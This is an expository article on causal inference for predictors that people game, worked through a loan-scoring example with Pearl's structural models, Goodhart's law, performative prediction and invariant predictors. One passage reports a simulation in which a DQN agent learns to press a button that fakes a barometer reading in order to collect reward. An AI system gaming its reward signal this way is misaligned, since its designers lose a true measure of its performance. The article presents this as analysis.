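# Causal inference for predictors that stay valid when people respond to them

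## Prediction, response and Pearl's causal models

Lenders, universities, employers and spam filters rely on predictors, which are rules, usually learned from past data, that map a person's recorded features to a guess about an outcome. People who learn how such a rule works may change their features to get a better result. If the change doesn't affect the outcome, a rule that fitted past data well becomes less accurate, a problem often discussed as Goodhart's law. Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning that studies these responses. Causal inference, the study of what happens to one quantity when something changes another, offers a way to work out beforehand which features will keep predicting the outcome. Its best-known formal language in computer science is the structural causal model of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles.

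Loan scoring illustrates most of the ideas. A lender uses two features of each applicant, income and a payment record from a credit bureau, to predict whether the applicant will repay.

### What a predictor learns

In supervised learning, a program takes past cases with known outcomes and fits a rule that predicts those outcomes from the features. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates this with sea snails. For each number of rings on the shell, the program counts the males and females and guesses the more common sex. The rule guesses "male" for snails with up to eight rings and "female" for those with nine or more. It makes many mistakes, but no other rule based on rings alone makes fewer. The procedure does not depend on why rings and sex are related.

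The lender's case follows the same logic with more features. Let X denote income, Z the payment record and Y repayment. The lender's program approximates P(Y | X = x, Z = z), the distribution of repayment among people with income x and record z, and turns it into a score, such as the average repayment in that group.

Guarantees about how such a rule performs on new cases hold only if those cases resemble the old ones. Researchers usually assume that a fixed process generates all the data, past and future, but this assumption can fail for many reasons. Gultchin (2023), in *Causal and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes image classifiers that learn to recognise cows from photographs with green pasture in the background and then misclassify cows on a beach. The classifier does not cause that change of background, but in lending, using the score can itself change the data, because applicants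 have a reason to alter what the lender sees.

### A causal model of the lending case

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each of which produces its variable from that variable's direct causes and some noise. For the lender, let 0 stand for the average applicant on every scale, and let

X = U_X (income)
Y = X + U_Y (repayment)
Z = Y + U_Z (payment record)

The U terms are noise: U_Y covers everything besides income that affects repayment, such as illness or careful habits, and U_Z covers whatever makes the record differ from actual repayment, such as clerical errors. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) uses the same three equations for unnamed variables, with independent standard normal noise. In the lending example, Y has to be simplified to describe how well a person repays debts in general, both old ones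 and the new loan, so that a record of past payments can be an effect of Y.

The equations run in one direction only, from the right-hand side to the left. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, define causation by this asymmetry. A variable is a direct cause of another if it appears in the function that assigns the other's value, and it is a cause if it is a direct cause of the other or of any of the other's causes. Income is therefore a direct cause of repayment and an indirect cause of the record. The graph of the model has one arrow for each direct cause:

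X → Y → Z

Missing arrows express many of the graph's assumptions. The graph has no arrow from the record to repayment, so a better record does not make anyone repay more. It also has no direct arrow from income to the record, so income affects the record only through repayment.

We can derive from these equations the predictors that a lender with plenty of past data would arrive at. With no features, the best guess for everyone is 0, and the average squared error is 2. With income alone, the best guess is x, and the error falls to 1. With the record alone, it is 2z/3, and the error is about 0.67. With both, it is (x + z)/2, and the error is 0.5. The record is therefore the better single predictor, although it causes nothing in the model. A noisy trace of an outcome can be more informative than one of its causes, so a lender who looked only at accuracy would keep using the record.

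### Seeing and doing

Suppose someone sets every applicant's record to 2, whatever their payments were. Pearl writes this intervention as do(Z = 2). In the model, it replaces the equation for Z with Z = 2 and leaves the other two equations unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrow into Z.

The notation distinguishes observing a value from setting it, which ordinary probability notation does not. P(Y | Z = 2) is the distribution of repayment among applicants whose record is 2 without intervention. P(Y | do(Z = 2)) is the distribution of repayment among all applicants if everyone's record is set to 2. In the lending model, the first distribution has an average of 4/3, because people with good records tend to repay. The second has an average of 0, the same as for the whole population, because the equation for repayment does not contain the record.

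*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with two dice. An observer sees only their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference is 0. If the observer misreports the sum as 2, the probability that the difference is 0 stays at one in six. Likewise, padding a payment record doesn't change the applicant's probability of repaying.

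For income the two questions have the same answer. Setting income to x gives Y = x + U_Y, with average x, which is also the average among people who happen to earn x. The full distribution makes the pattern visible. Before any intervention it factors along the arrows:

P(x, y, z) = P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y)

An intervention removes the factor for the variable it sets and keeps the rest. The factor P(y | x) remains after do(X = x). After do(Z = z), the remaining factors are P(x) P(y | x), which do not contain z.

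The agreement for income depends on an assumption that real lending data may well violate, namely that the noise terms are independent. Let H stand for family wealth, which the lender does not record. Wealthy parents can help their children into well-paid work, and they can also cover a missed instalment. H is then a hidden common cause of income and repayment, with arrows into both:

X = H + U_X
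Y = X + H + U_Y

If H has variance 1, like the noise terms, people with income x repay 1.5x on average, but if we set everyone's income to x, they would repay x on average. The difference, a third of the apparent effect of income, comes from the parents.

A hidden common cause can even reverse the sign of a relation. In a second example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors give a drug mostly to patients with a certain symptom, which only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop. Resistant people tend to survive anyway. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who did not. But the drug does harm on average, since 25% would survive if everybody had to take it and 40% would if nobody did.

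Replacing one equation while keeping the others is also a claim about the world because, as Pearl and colleagues point out, it assumes that the intervention has no side effects. For example, an applicant who pays a firm to clean up their record has less money left for instalments, so for that applicant the record would need another arrow in the model.

Modifying equations to represent interventions is older than Pearl's notation. The economist Trygve Haavelmo did this in 1943, and Robert Strotz and Herman Wold wrote of "wiping out" an equation in 1960. Pearl has credited the link between this operation and graphs to a slide in a lecture that the philosopher Peter Spirtes gave in Uppsala in 1991. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, count three major formal frameworks for causation, which are potential outcomes, structural equations and directed graphs. Pearl's models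 combine the last two and derive potential outcomes from them, whereas the first framework starts with potential outcomes.

### Three levels of question

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if something about it had been different. The lending model without the hidden common cause has an answer at each level.

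| Level | The lender's question | In symbols | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How much do people with a record of 2 repay, on average? | E[Y \| Z = 2] | 1.33 |
| Intervention | How much would people repay, on average, if someone set every record to 2? | E[Y \| do(Z = 2)] | 0 |
| Counterfactual | This applicant has income 1 and record 2. How much would they repay with income 2? | E[Y_{X=2} \| X = 1, Z = 2] | 2.5 |

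The subscript in the last row marks repayment as it would be if income were 2, while the part after the bar describes the applicant as they are. No expression with do( ) can describe both the imagined situation and the actual one.

Pearl and colleagues compute a counterfactual in three steps, which they call abduction, action and prediction. One such counterfactual is how much a past customer with income 1, repayment 0.5 and record 1.5 would have repaid if their income had been 2.

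1. Infer the noise. The equations give U_Y = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and U_Z = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.
2. Change the equation. Replace X = U_X by X = 2.
3. Recompute with the same noise. Repayment becomes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the record becomes 1.5 + 1 = 2.5.

Average repayment across all customers under do(X = 2) is 2. This customer would have repaid less than that, because whatever held their repayments down at the lower income would still be there at the higher one. If the record had changed instead, say from 1.5 to 3, repayment would have stayed at 0.5.

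The lender has not yet seen a new applicant's repayment, so it can narrow down the noise but not infer it exactly. For the applicant in the table, U_Y + U_Z equals record minus income, which is 1. The two terms have the same variance, so the best estimate of U_Y is half the sum, 0.5. With income at 2, expected repayment is then 2.5.

Answering questions at a higher level takes more than data from the levels below. Pearl's example is a shop that wonders what would happen if it doubled a price. The shop can't answer this from past sales alone, because customers may react differently than they did when the price was high for some other reason. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level are not enough to answer every question at the levels above it.

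The lending model shows how this happens. Reverse every arrow, so that the record causes repayment and repayment causes income:

Z = V_Z
Y = (2/3)Z + V_Y
X = (1/2)Y + V_X

With independent normal noise of variance 3, 2/3 and 1/2 respectively, these equations generate the same joint distribution as the original ones. Every predictor is equally accurate under both models, and no amount of past data could show the lender which one is right. Yet in the reversed model, setting every record to 2 raises average repayment to 1.33, and raising incomes has no effect. Loftus (2024), in *Position*, concludes from a similar set of graphs that someone who only predicts can ignore the direction of the arrows, but someone who wants to know the result of an intervention has to commit to one graph. The lender has to choose that graph using knowledge from outside the data, in this case knowledge of how credit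 bureaus compile their files. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* warns that causal inference is "no panacea", since it rests on judgements about the problem that data alone cannot verify.

### How people respond

A causal model predicts what happens when a feature changes, but not which changes people will make. For that, most of the literature uses a model from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper's opening example is a school that admits pupils partly on the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. Parents who learn of this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

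Hardt and colleagues describe the situation as a game with two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury goes first and publishes a classifier f, which gives each possible set of features x either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant has true features x and may present features y instead, at a cost c(x, y). Contestant picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

This choice is the best response. Moving from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1) is worth 2. If staying put has no cost, people who already qualify stay where they are, and everyone else moves to the acceptable point with the lowest cost, if that cost is less than 2.

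Suppose the lender approves everyone whose score (x + z)/2 is at least 1. Suppose an extra unit of record costs an applicant 0.5, perhaps in fees and time spent disputing accurate but damaging entries, and an extra unit of income costs 3. Raising the record is the cheaper way to raise the score, so nobody raises their income. An applicant with income 1 and record 0 has a score of 0.5, buys one unit of record for 0.5 and gets the loan. For less than 2, an applicant can buy almost four units, which add almost 2 to the score. Everyone with an original score above −1 therefore ends up approved. With the noise terms given earlier, approvals rise from about 21% of applicants to about 79%, but no applicant repays more than before.

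The model is deliberately simple. Contestant knows the classifier, both players know the cost function, and Contestant never miscalculates. Hardt and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that a classifier is hard to keep secret, since information leaks and outsiders can often reconstruct a rule from its decisions. Later work relaxes other parts of the model. Miller and colleagues need only approximate best responses for their main results, and *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) lets people differ in how much they want a given decision. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still presents the game with a best-responding Contestant as the common formulation.

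In the original game, Jury's accuracy is the probability that f, applied to the features Contestant presents, matches the correct label for the features Contestant started with. Contestant's response therefore cannot change the correct label. This assumption suits unread books and disputed credit entries, but not an applicant who takes a better-paid job, because in the lending model that person will also repay more.

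Miller and colleagues remove the restriction by joining the two models. The cost function determines which features a person changes and by how much. The structural causal model then determines what becomes of the outcome. If Δ(x) denotes the features that a person with original features x ends up with, the outcome after the response is the counterfactual

Y_{X := Δ(x)}, given X = x

where X now stands for all of a person's features, and only those that the person has altered count as set from outside. The expression belongs to the third level, which may seem odd for a forecast. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) follows Pearl in treating interventional questions as typically about the future and counterfactual ones as about the past. But the size of each applicant's change depends on where that applicant started, and the starting point is also evidence about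 their noise terms. Pearl and colleagues describe the same difficulty in medicine. A policy of adding 5 mg/l of insulin to every patient's existing level sets no common value for anyone, so a single do-expression cannot represent it, and the three-step procedure can.

The lender has to commit to a rule before applicants make their choice. In its past data, where nobody had yet altered the features, the most accurate predictor uses income and record together, followed by the record alone and then income alone. The lender needs to know which of these predictors will still be accurate once applicants have responded to it.

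## How a correlation fails when people act on it

### A uniform shift in one feature

Suppose the lender starts with its most accurate predictor, (x + z)/2. Every applicant then raises their payment record by the same amount m, and nobody's repayment changes. In the causal model, only the equation for the record is different:

Z = Y + U_Z + m

Every score rises by m/2, but repayment does not change. The predictor was right on average, with a mean squared error of 0.5. It is now too high by m/2 on average, which adds the square of m/2 to the error and makes it 0.5 + m²/4. The predictor with income alone keeps its error of 1, because m appears in neither income nor repayment. The predictor with the record alone, 2z/3, has the largest increase in error, from 0.67 to 0.67 + 4m²/9.

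| Shift m | Error with income and record | Error with record alone | Error with income alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.44 | 1.00 |

The two-feature predictor does better than income alone only until m reaches √2 (about 1.41), or roughly 0.8 standard deviations of the original record. Beyond m = 2.45, the lender would do better to guess 0 for everyone.

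This damage is easy to repair by fitting the predictor again. Adding the same constant to everyone's record doesn't change the record's variance or its covariances with income and repayment, so the new predictor has the same weights and a new intercept, (x + z)/2 − m/2, and the error returns to 0.5. Even before the repair, a lender that funds a fixed number of people from the top of the list still funds the same people, because the ranking hasn't changed. But if a lender approves scores of 1 or more and m is 2, approvals rise from 21% of applicants to 50%, and the lender has to wait for those loans to succeed or fail before it has the data for a new intercept. The repair also depends on everyone's record changing by the same amount, since no intercept can undo changes that differ from person to person.

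### The same problem in economics

Economists described this failure before machine learning existed. Haavelmo (1944), in the chapter *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, asked why simple relations that fit past data often break down on new data. He answered using the term "autonomy", which he took from Ragnar Frisch. A relation has more autonomy if it keeps holding under more changes elsewhere in the system.

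Haavelmo illustrates this with a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road can give an accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed, and that relation is enough for a driver to keep to a chosen speed. But it depends on all the car's working parts and may no longer hold if any of them changes. The laws of friction, by contrast, hold for one part of the mechanism even when other parts change.

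He called a relation confluent if it combines several others, and pointed out that it can never have more autonomy than the relations it combines. The lender's formula (x + z)/2 is confluent because it combines the equation for repayment with the equation for the record. The rule that people with income x repay x on average depends only on the equation for repayment, as long as the noise terms are independent.

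Haavelmo warned that no mathematical test can distinguish the original equations from the derived ones, which is the difficulty the lender had with the reversed arrows. He also pointed out that a relation with little autonomy can last for a long time if nothing disturbs it. Decades of accurate predictions from payment records are therefore weak evidence of what will happen once applicants know that the record counts.

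In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the authorities had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when the authorities try to use it for control.

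The remark was half a joke, and Goodhart says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He gives no figures for the breakdowns, and an oil shock and a property boom and bust disturbed the same years. The evidence that targeting itself caused the breakdowns is the contrast between measures that were chosen as targets and measures that were not. That contrast is suggestive, but it has another possible explanation, which the next part of this section returns to.

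Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a change of policy will change the equations economists want to use to predict its effects. The equations of an economic model describe decisions that people make because those decisions suit their circumstances, and policy is part of those circumstances.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates of its effect treated the credit as permanent, but a firm that expects it to disappear next year has a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that if the credit is typically off for five years and then on for one, switching it on raises the desired stock of equipment about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit method implies. He expected a somewhat smaller ratio under realistic delays. The figure comes from a simple model of an industry rather than data on actual firms, but it shows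 that people's expectations about a rule can matter more than any refinement in how economists fit the data.

Lucas also discussed adjusting the intercept, the repair that worked for the uniform shift. Forecasters at the time routinely lowered an equation's intercept if its recent predictions had been too high, which improved their forecasts. Lucas did not object to this, but he argued that forecasting the economy well under current policy gives no evidence about what a different policy would do. Similarly, a lender that keeps updating its intercept may predict well year after year and still not know how applicants would respond if it doubled the weight on the record.

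### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

People now use "Goodhart's law" for several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. In each, someone (the "regulator") uses a proxy to pursue a goal, and the statistical relation between the proxy and the goal collapses.

| Kind | What breaks the relation | A lending example |
|---|---|---|
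| Regressional | Selecting high values of a noisy proxy also selects favourable noise | Applicants with a record of 2 repay only 1.33 on average |
| Extremal | The proxy reaches values at which the old relation no longer holds | A lender with data on ordinary incomes scores a lottery winner |
| Causal | The regulator's own intervention changes the relation | The lender deletes old missed payments from some of its files |
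| Adversarial | Someone with different goals acts on the proxy or its causes | Applicants pay a firm to clean up their records |

The regressional kind can occur even when nobody changes their behaviour, and only an exact proxy avoids it. A fitted predictor already allows for it on average, which is why the lender multiplies the record by 2/3. Regression is also the other possible explanation of Goodhart's observation. If central banks picked the measure of money with the best past fit, they probably picked one whose fit was partly luck, and that fit would tend to weaken even if nobody had reacted to the target.

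Selection alone can also produce extremal effects. The true relation may be a curve that looks straight over the observed range, or a different process may take over beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low when the wind is too strong for them. More data from the extreme range would help with both problems.

Causal effects are different because a correct account of the undisturbed data does not prevent them. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three routes, which correspond to places in a causal graph:

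- In metric manipulation, someone sets the proxy itself, like a teacher who changes the grades. This is do(Z = z) in the lending model.
- The regulator may instead set a variable that lies between the goal and the proxy. If repayment reaches the record through a bank's monthly report, altering the reports improves the record and leaves repayment alone.
- The regulator may set a shared cause of both. In the version of the lending model with family wealth, people with income x repay 1.5x on average. If a programme gave all applicants the same family wealth, each extra unit of income would go with only one extra unit of repayment, because wealth would no longer contribute to the correlation.

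The adversarial kind depends on who acts, and the mechanism can be any of the others. When a lender rewards good records, applicants have a reason to look for other ways to improve them, which Manheim and Garrabrant classify as metric manipulation by the agent. The credit-repair case is therefore both adversarial and causal. The causal part matters most to the lender because it determines which correlations disappear. The adversarial part makes the disturbance likely, because applicants will look for exactly the changes the rule rewards.

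A learning program can make the causal mistake without any opponent. Ashton (2021), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a small simulation in which a dog decides whether to go for a walk and whether to wear a coat. High air pressure usually brings sunshine. The dog cannot observe the pressure, but it can see a barometer and press a button that sets the barometer to "high". The best policy is to wait for a genuine high reading.

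Ashton trained two standard algorithms, A2C and DQN, ten times each. A2C found the best policy every time and earned an average reward of 4.15. DQN always learned to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat, which earned an average reward of 2.05. Ashton suspects the cause was DQN's stored experience, which did not record whether the button had produced a high reading and so mixed real readings with manufactured ones. A lender would have the same problem with a file that mixed honest and padded records without marking which were which.

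### Data that depend on the predictor

Lucas suggested treating the parameters of people's behaviour as a function of policy and estimating that function. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to machine learning. Let θ be the parameters of a predictor, such as its weights and intercept. The distribution map D takes each θ to D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that arises once an institution uses that predictor. In causal terms, the paper describes D(θ) as the distribution under an intervention that sets the predictor's parameters to θ.

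Ordinary supervised learning minimises the average loss ℓ, for instance the squared error, on a fixed distribution. Performative risk is the average loss on the distribution that the predictor itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(data; θ)], with the data drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear in both the loss and the data. In the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) conclude that an institution can therefore lower its risk in two ways, by fitting current data better (learning) or by influencing people so that the data become easier to predict (steering).

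A predictor is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any predictor on the data it induces, so refitting on those data would return the same predictor. A predictor is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a predictor's loss on the data it would itself induce.

In the lending model, suppose that an applicant's benefit, such as a better interest rate, equals their score. Suppose also that raising the record by d costs d²/8 and that nobody can change their income. If the record has weight b, the applicant maximises bd − d²/8 by raising the record by 4b. At the original weight of 0.5, everyone raises their record by 2. Perdomo and colleagues also combine linear benefits with quadratic costs in a credit-scoring simulation.

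If the lender can refit its intercept, one round of retraining solves the problem. Retraining keeps the original weights, sets the intercept to −1, and gives an error of 0.5. Applicants respond only to the weights, so the new intercept does not change their behaviour, and the retrained predictor is both stable and optimal.

Now suppose, somewhat artificially, that the lender's software fixes the intercept at 0 and can adjust only the weights. The best weight on income is then 1 − b, and if applicants raise their records by s, the error is

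(1 − b)² + b² + b²s²

The last term is the error from scores that are too high on average. When the lender retrains, it treats s as given, because its latest data contain only one value of s. The stable weight is the one that minimises the error for the shift it causes, 4b. It is about 0.295 and gives an error of 0.705. A lender that accounts for its own influence substitutes s = 4b into the formula before minimising it, and obtains a weight of 0.25 and an error of 0.6875. With that weight, applicants add 1 to their records, and retraining on those data would move the lender away from the optimum to a weight of 0.33.

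### When retraining settles down

In the example, a lender starts with a weight of 0.5 and retrains after each round of responses. The weight moves to 0.17, then 0.41, 0.21 and 0.37, and slowly approaches 0.295. It overshoots because each new weight is fitted to the padding that the previous weight caused.

If padding costs half as much, retraining never settles. The weight ends up alternating between 0.07 and 0.43, and the error between about 0.87 and 2.63, which is clearly worse on average than using income alone. A good predictor exists in this case too, since a weight of about 0.17 would keep the error at 0.77.

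Perdomo and colleagues prove a general result about when retraining works. It has three conditions:

1. The data respond gradually. If two predictors differ by some distance, the distributions they induce differ by at most ε times that distance. (They measure the difference between distributions by how far one would have to move the probability to turn one into the other.)
2. The loss is smooth. Its slope with respect to the parameters changes by at most β times any change in the data or the parameters.
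3. The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ.

If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable predictor. Each round multiplies the distance to that predictor by at most εβ/γ. When that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to under a thousandth of its original size. Perdomo and colleagues also show that convergence can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Their simulation uses a real credit data set, but a formula generates the applicants' responses, so the simulation cannot show whether ε is small in actual lending.

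In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a public forecast could come true even though people react to it. They showed that such a forecast exists as long as the outcome varies continuously with it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the convergence theorem as a counterpart of this result for predictors that cannot be perfectly accurate.

### Why a stable predictor may be a poor one

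Stability concerns only the data that a predictor produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because those data give no reason to change the current predictor, even when a better one exists.

The difference can be large. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives an abstract example in which the loss on a data point z is z(θ² + 1) and deploying θ produces data with mean √(a₁θ + a₀). With both constants set to 1, θ = 0 minimizes the average loss on any data with a positive mean, so retraining reaches θ = 0 in one step and stays there, with a risk of 1. Deploying θ = −0.9 would lower the mean enough to reduce the risk to 0.57, but data gathered at θ = 0 would not reveal this, however much was collected.

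Perdomo and colleagues prove that, when the loss is strongly convex, a stable predictor and an optimal one differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Retraining therefore gets close to the optimum when people hardly respond. But when they respond strongly, which is the case that worries lenders most, the bound is too loose to be useful.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the general position in early 2026 similarly: without extra assumptions, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. An institution can check stability by refitting the predictor on its current data, but to confirm that a predictor is optimal, it must know how every alternative would perform after deployment. It can learn this by trying out predictors on real people or from a model of the distribution map. If the model is good enough to simulate responses, the institution can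 do most of its search before anyone receives a decision.

Performative prediction covers more than gaming. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, drivers who follow a navigation system onto the fastest road can congest it without trying to manipulate anything. A bank's prediction can also change the outcome directly, if a high risk score leads to a high interest rate and the rate leads to default. The framework can cover these cases because it doesn't specify why the data change. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), performative prediction differs from strategic classification mainly in assuming a smooth response instead of modelling what people want.

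Because D is so general, it treats the whole response as one unit, but a lender needs to know which part of the distribution will move. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, distinguishes covariate shift, in which only the distribution of the features changes, from concept shift, in which the relation between features and outcome changes as well. If applicants in the basic lending model take better-paid jobs, a lender that uses income alone faces a covariate shift, because people with income x still repay x on average. If they pad their records, a lender that uses the record faces a concept shift, even though nobody's repayment has changed, because a recorded value of 2 now belongs to people whose recorded values used to be lower.

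The distribution map alone does not show which of these will happen. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) uses do( ) to write performative risk as the expected loss when someone switches the system on and sets its parameters to θ. It also notes that the original framework has no term for leaving the system off, so it cannot express the effect of introducing a predictor. A structural causal model can represent the system both on and off, and it divides the response into separate equations. The lender can then ask whether applicants can change each equation.

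## Which features keep their relation to the outcome under intervention

In the basic lending model, applicants can change their income or their record, but neither change alters the equation for repayment, Y = X + U_Y, so income keeps its relation to repayment.

### The invariance argument

The same reasoning applies to any outcome that an equation Y = f(C, U) produces from its direct causes C and noise U. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) gives three conditions under which P(Y | C) is the same in every environment, where an environment is a population, place or period whose data follow their own distribution:

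1. The function f is the same in every environment.
2. The noise U has the same distribution in every environment.
3. The noise is independent of the causes in every environment.

Because the noise is independent of the causes, people whose causes have the value c have the same noise distribution as everyone else, and that distribution is the same in every environment. The function that turns c and the noise into an outcome is also the same in every environment, so these people's outcomes have the same distribution everywhere. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the idea to Haavelmo's 1943 work.

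The argument holds however much people change their features, as long as the equation for the outcome stays the same. If the lender charges people with low scores a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes repayment harder, f has changed. If a recession lowers repayment at every income, the distribution of the noise has changed. Any direct cause that the lender doesn't record becomes part of the noise, which is why the usual statement of the argument assumes that the features include all direct causes.

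The causal predictor's error can change even when its relation to the outcome is invariant. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, point out that its squared error stays the same if the noise in the outcome's equation is additive and independent, as in the lending model, where the error is always 1. But if people on low incomes repaid more erratically than others, the error would rise whenever more of them applied, though the predictor would still be right on average at each income.

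Even when the causal relation f is stable, the lender also has to know f at the incomes people move to. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) shows that once interventions move the features outside the range of the old data, the lender needs strong assumptions about the shape of f, for example that it continues in a straight line.

### The smallest worst-case error

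Suppose the lender predicts repayment by ax + bz. Then something raises everyone's income by k, and everyone also pads their record by m. The mean squared error is

(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b² + [(1 − a − b)k − bm]²

Only the last term depends on the shifts. If the record has any weight, a large enough m makes the error as large as we like. If the record has no weight but a differs from 1, a large enough k does the same. With a = 1 and b = 0, the last term is zero for every k and m, and the error is 1. The predictor that uses income alone, with its causal weight, therefore has the smallest worst-case error.

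Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the general version:

f_causal = argmin over f of sup over Q of E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

Here ℓ is the loss, and Q ranges over the distributions that can arise when someone sets the features to arbitrary values. The result assumes that the features include every direct cause of the outcome and that no intervention acts on the outcome itself. Statisticians call such a predictor minimax, because it minimises the maximum loss.

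This guarantee covers the worst case and gives little information about the typical one. In the earlier table of shifts, the lender's two-feature predictor beats income alone as long as padding stays below about 1.41. A lender that knows a limit on the shift can do better still. If records may shift by at most m in either direction, the weight on the record that minimises the worst-case error is 1/(2 + m²), with the rest of the weight on income. For m = 2, the record gets a weight of 1/6, and the error never exceeds 0.83. As the limit grows, the weight on the record falls towards zero, so a lender that assumes no limit is left with the causal predictor.

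Bühlmann describes anchor regression, a method for exploiting such limits. It adds a penalty to ordinary regression, and the size of the penalty corresponds exactly to the strength of the shifts the predictor is protected against. That strength is hard to choose. If the lender plans for shifts of up to 2 and records shift by 5, the error is 1.42, well above the causal predictor's 1. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor that is optimal for one set of interventions can do worse than the causal predictor when the real interventions fall outside that set.

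Applicants also want a high score for little effort or expense, rather than to maximise the lender's error. Their responses may or may not reduce accuracy, so the worst-case bound can be loose, as Kühne and colleagues note. In simulations by Nastl and Hardt, causal features gave the best accuracy only after strong shifts, and in their tests on real datasets, predictors with all features did better throughout.

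### Effects that people cannot change

Kühne and colleagues begin with the example of a car insurer that predicts claims from the number of safety features in a car and the car's colour. Installing safety features lowers both the predicted and the true probability of a claim, while choosing another colour lowers only the prediction. If the insurer uses only features that cause claims, a change of colour can't affect its predictions, but it may be giving up more information than necessary.

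In the lending case, suppose the lender can also consult a court register of unpaid debts, W = Y + U_W, which applicants cannot edit. The noise U_W is independent of the rest and has variance 1. Like the payment record, the register is an effect of repayment and causes nothing. The predictor (x + w)/2 has an error of 0.5, half that of income alone. This error stays the same when applicants pad the payment record. It also stays the same when their income rises, provided the register has been updated to reflect the better repayment that follows.

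The set of features that Kühne and colleagues recommend is called the stable blanket. It contains:

- the direct causes of the outcome
- the direct effects of the outcome that people cannot alter, either directly or by altering another effect of the outcome
- the other direct causes of those unalterable effects, which help to interpret them (if some courts record debts more strictly than others, the lender should know which court made the entry)

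Under every permitted intervention, the predictor based on the stable blanket has the lowest error of any predictor that ignores the alterable effects and everything downstream of them. Kühne and colleagues also compare it with the predictor based on direct causes alone, allowing for people to respond differently to each. The stable-blanket predictor does at least as well if people try to maximise either the lender's error or their own prediction minus a cost. If people have other aims, the direct-causes predictor can do better.

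An effect of the outcome is sometimes worth keeping as a feature even if people can influence it. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the outcome is a fair coin flip, and people control a switch that changes how accurately a measurement shows it. The measurement is always correct when the switch is at 0 and wrong with probability p when it is at 1. The stable blanket is empty here, so a predictor that uses only the stable blanket can do no better than guess one half, for an average squared error of 0.25. However people set the switch, a predictor that uses both the measurement and the switch has an average squared error of at most p(1 − p), which is 0.09 if p is 0.1.

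### A hidden common cause

The independence condition fails in the version of the lending model with family wealth, where Y = X + H + U_Y. The noise in the repayment equation is then H + U_Y, which is correlated with income. People with income x have an average wealth of x/2, so a regression gives a slope of 1.5 although the causal effect of income is 1.

Suppose everyone's income rises by m while their wealth stays the same. The regression predictor, 1.5x, uses income partly as a proxy for wealth, so its predictions are now too high on average, and its error rises from 1.5 to 1.5 + m²/4. The causal predictor, x, includes only the effect of income itself, so its error stays at 2.

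| Rise in income m | Error of 1.5x (regression) | Error of x (causal effect) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 5.50 | 2.00 |

The two predictors perform equally well when incomes rise by exactly one standard deviation. Both use only income, which is a cause of repayment, so restricting a predictor to causal features does not make it stable unless its weights are causal too.

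The minimax result still holds here, but only for the causal weight. Christiansen and colleagues prove it provided that at least one possible intervention makes income independent of wealth, for example by assigning incomes at random. Under that intervention, no predictor based on income has an error below 2, because income then contains no information about H + U_Y. The predictor x has an error of exactly 2 under every intervention on income, so no other predictor has a smaller worst-case error. To find the causal weight, the lender needs an experiment, or data on wealth to adjust for the common cause, because regressing repayment on income alone gives a different weight.

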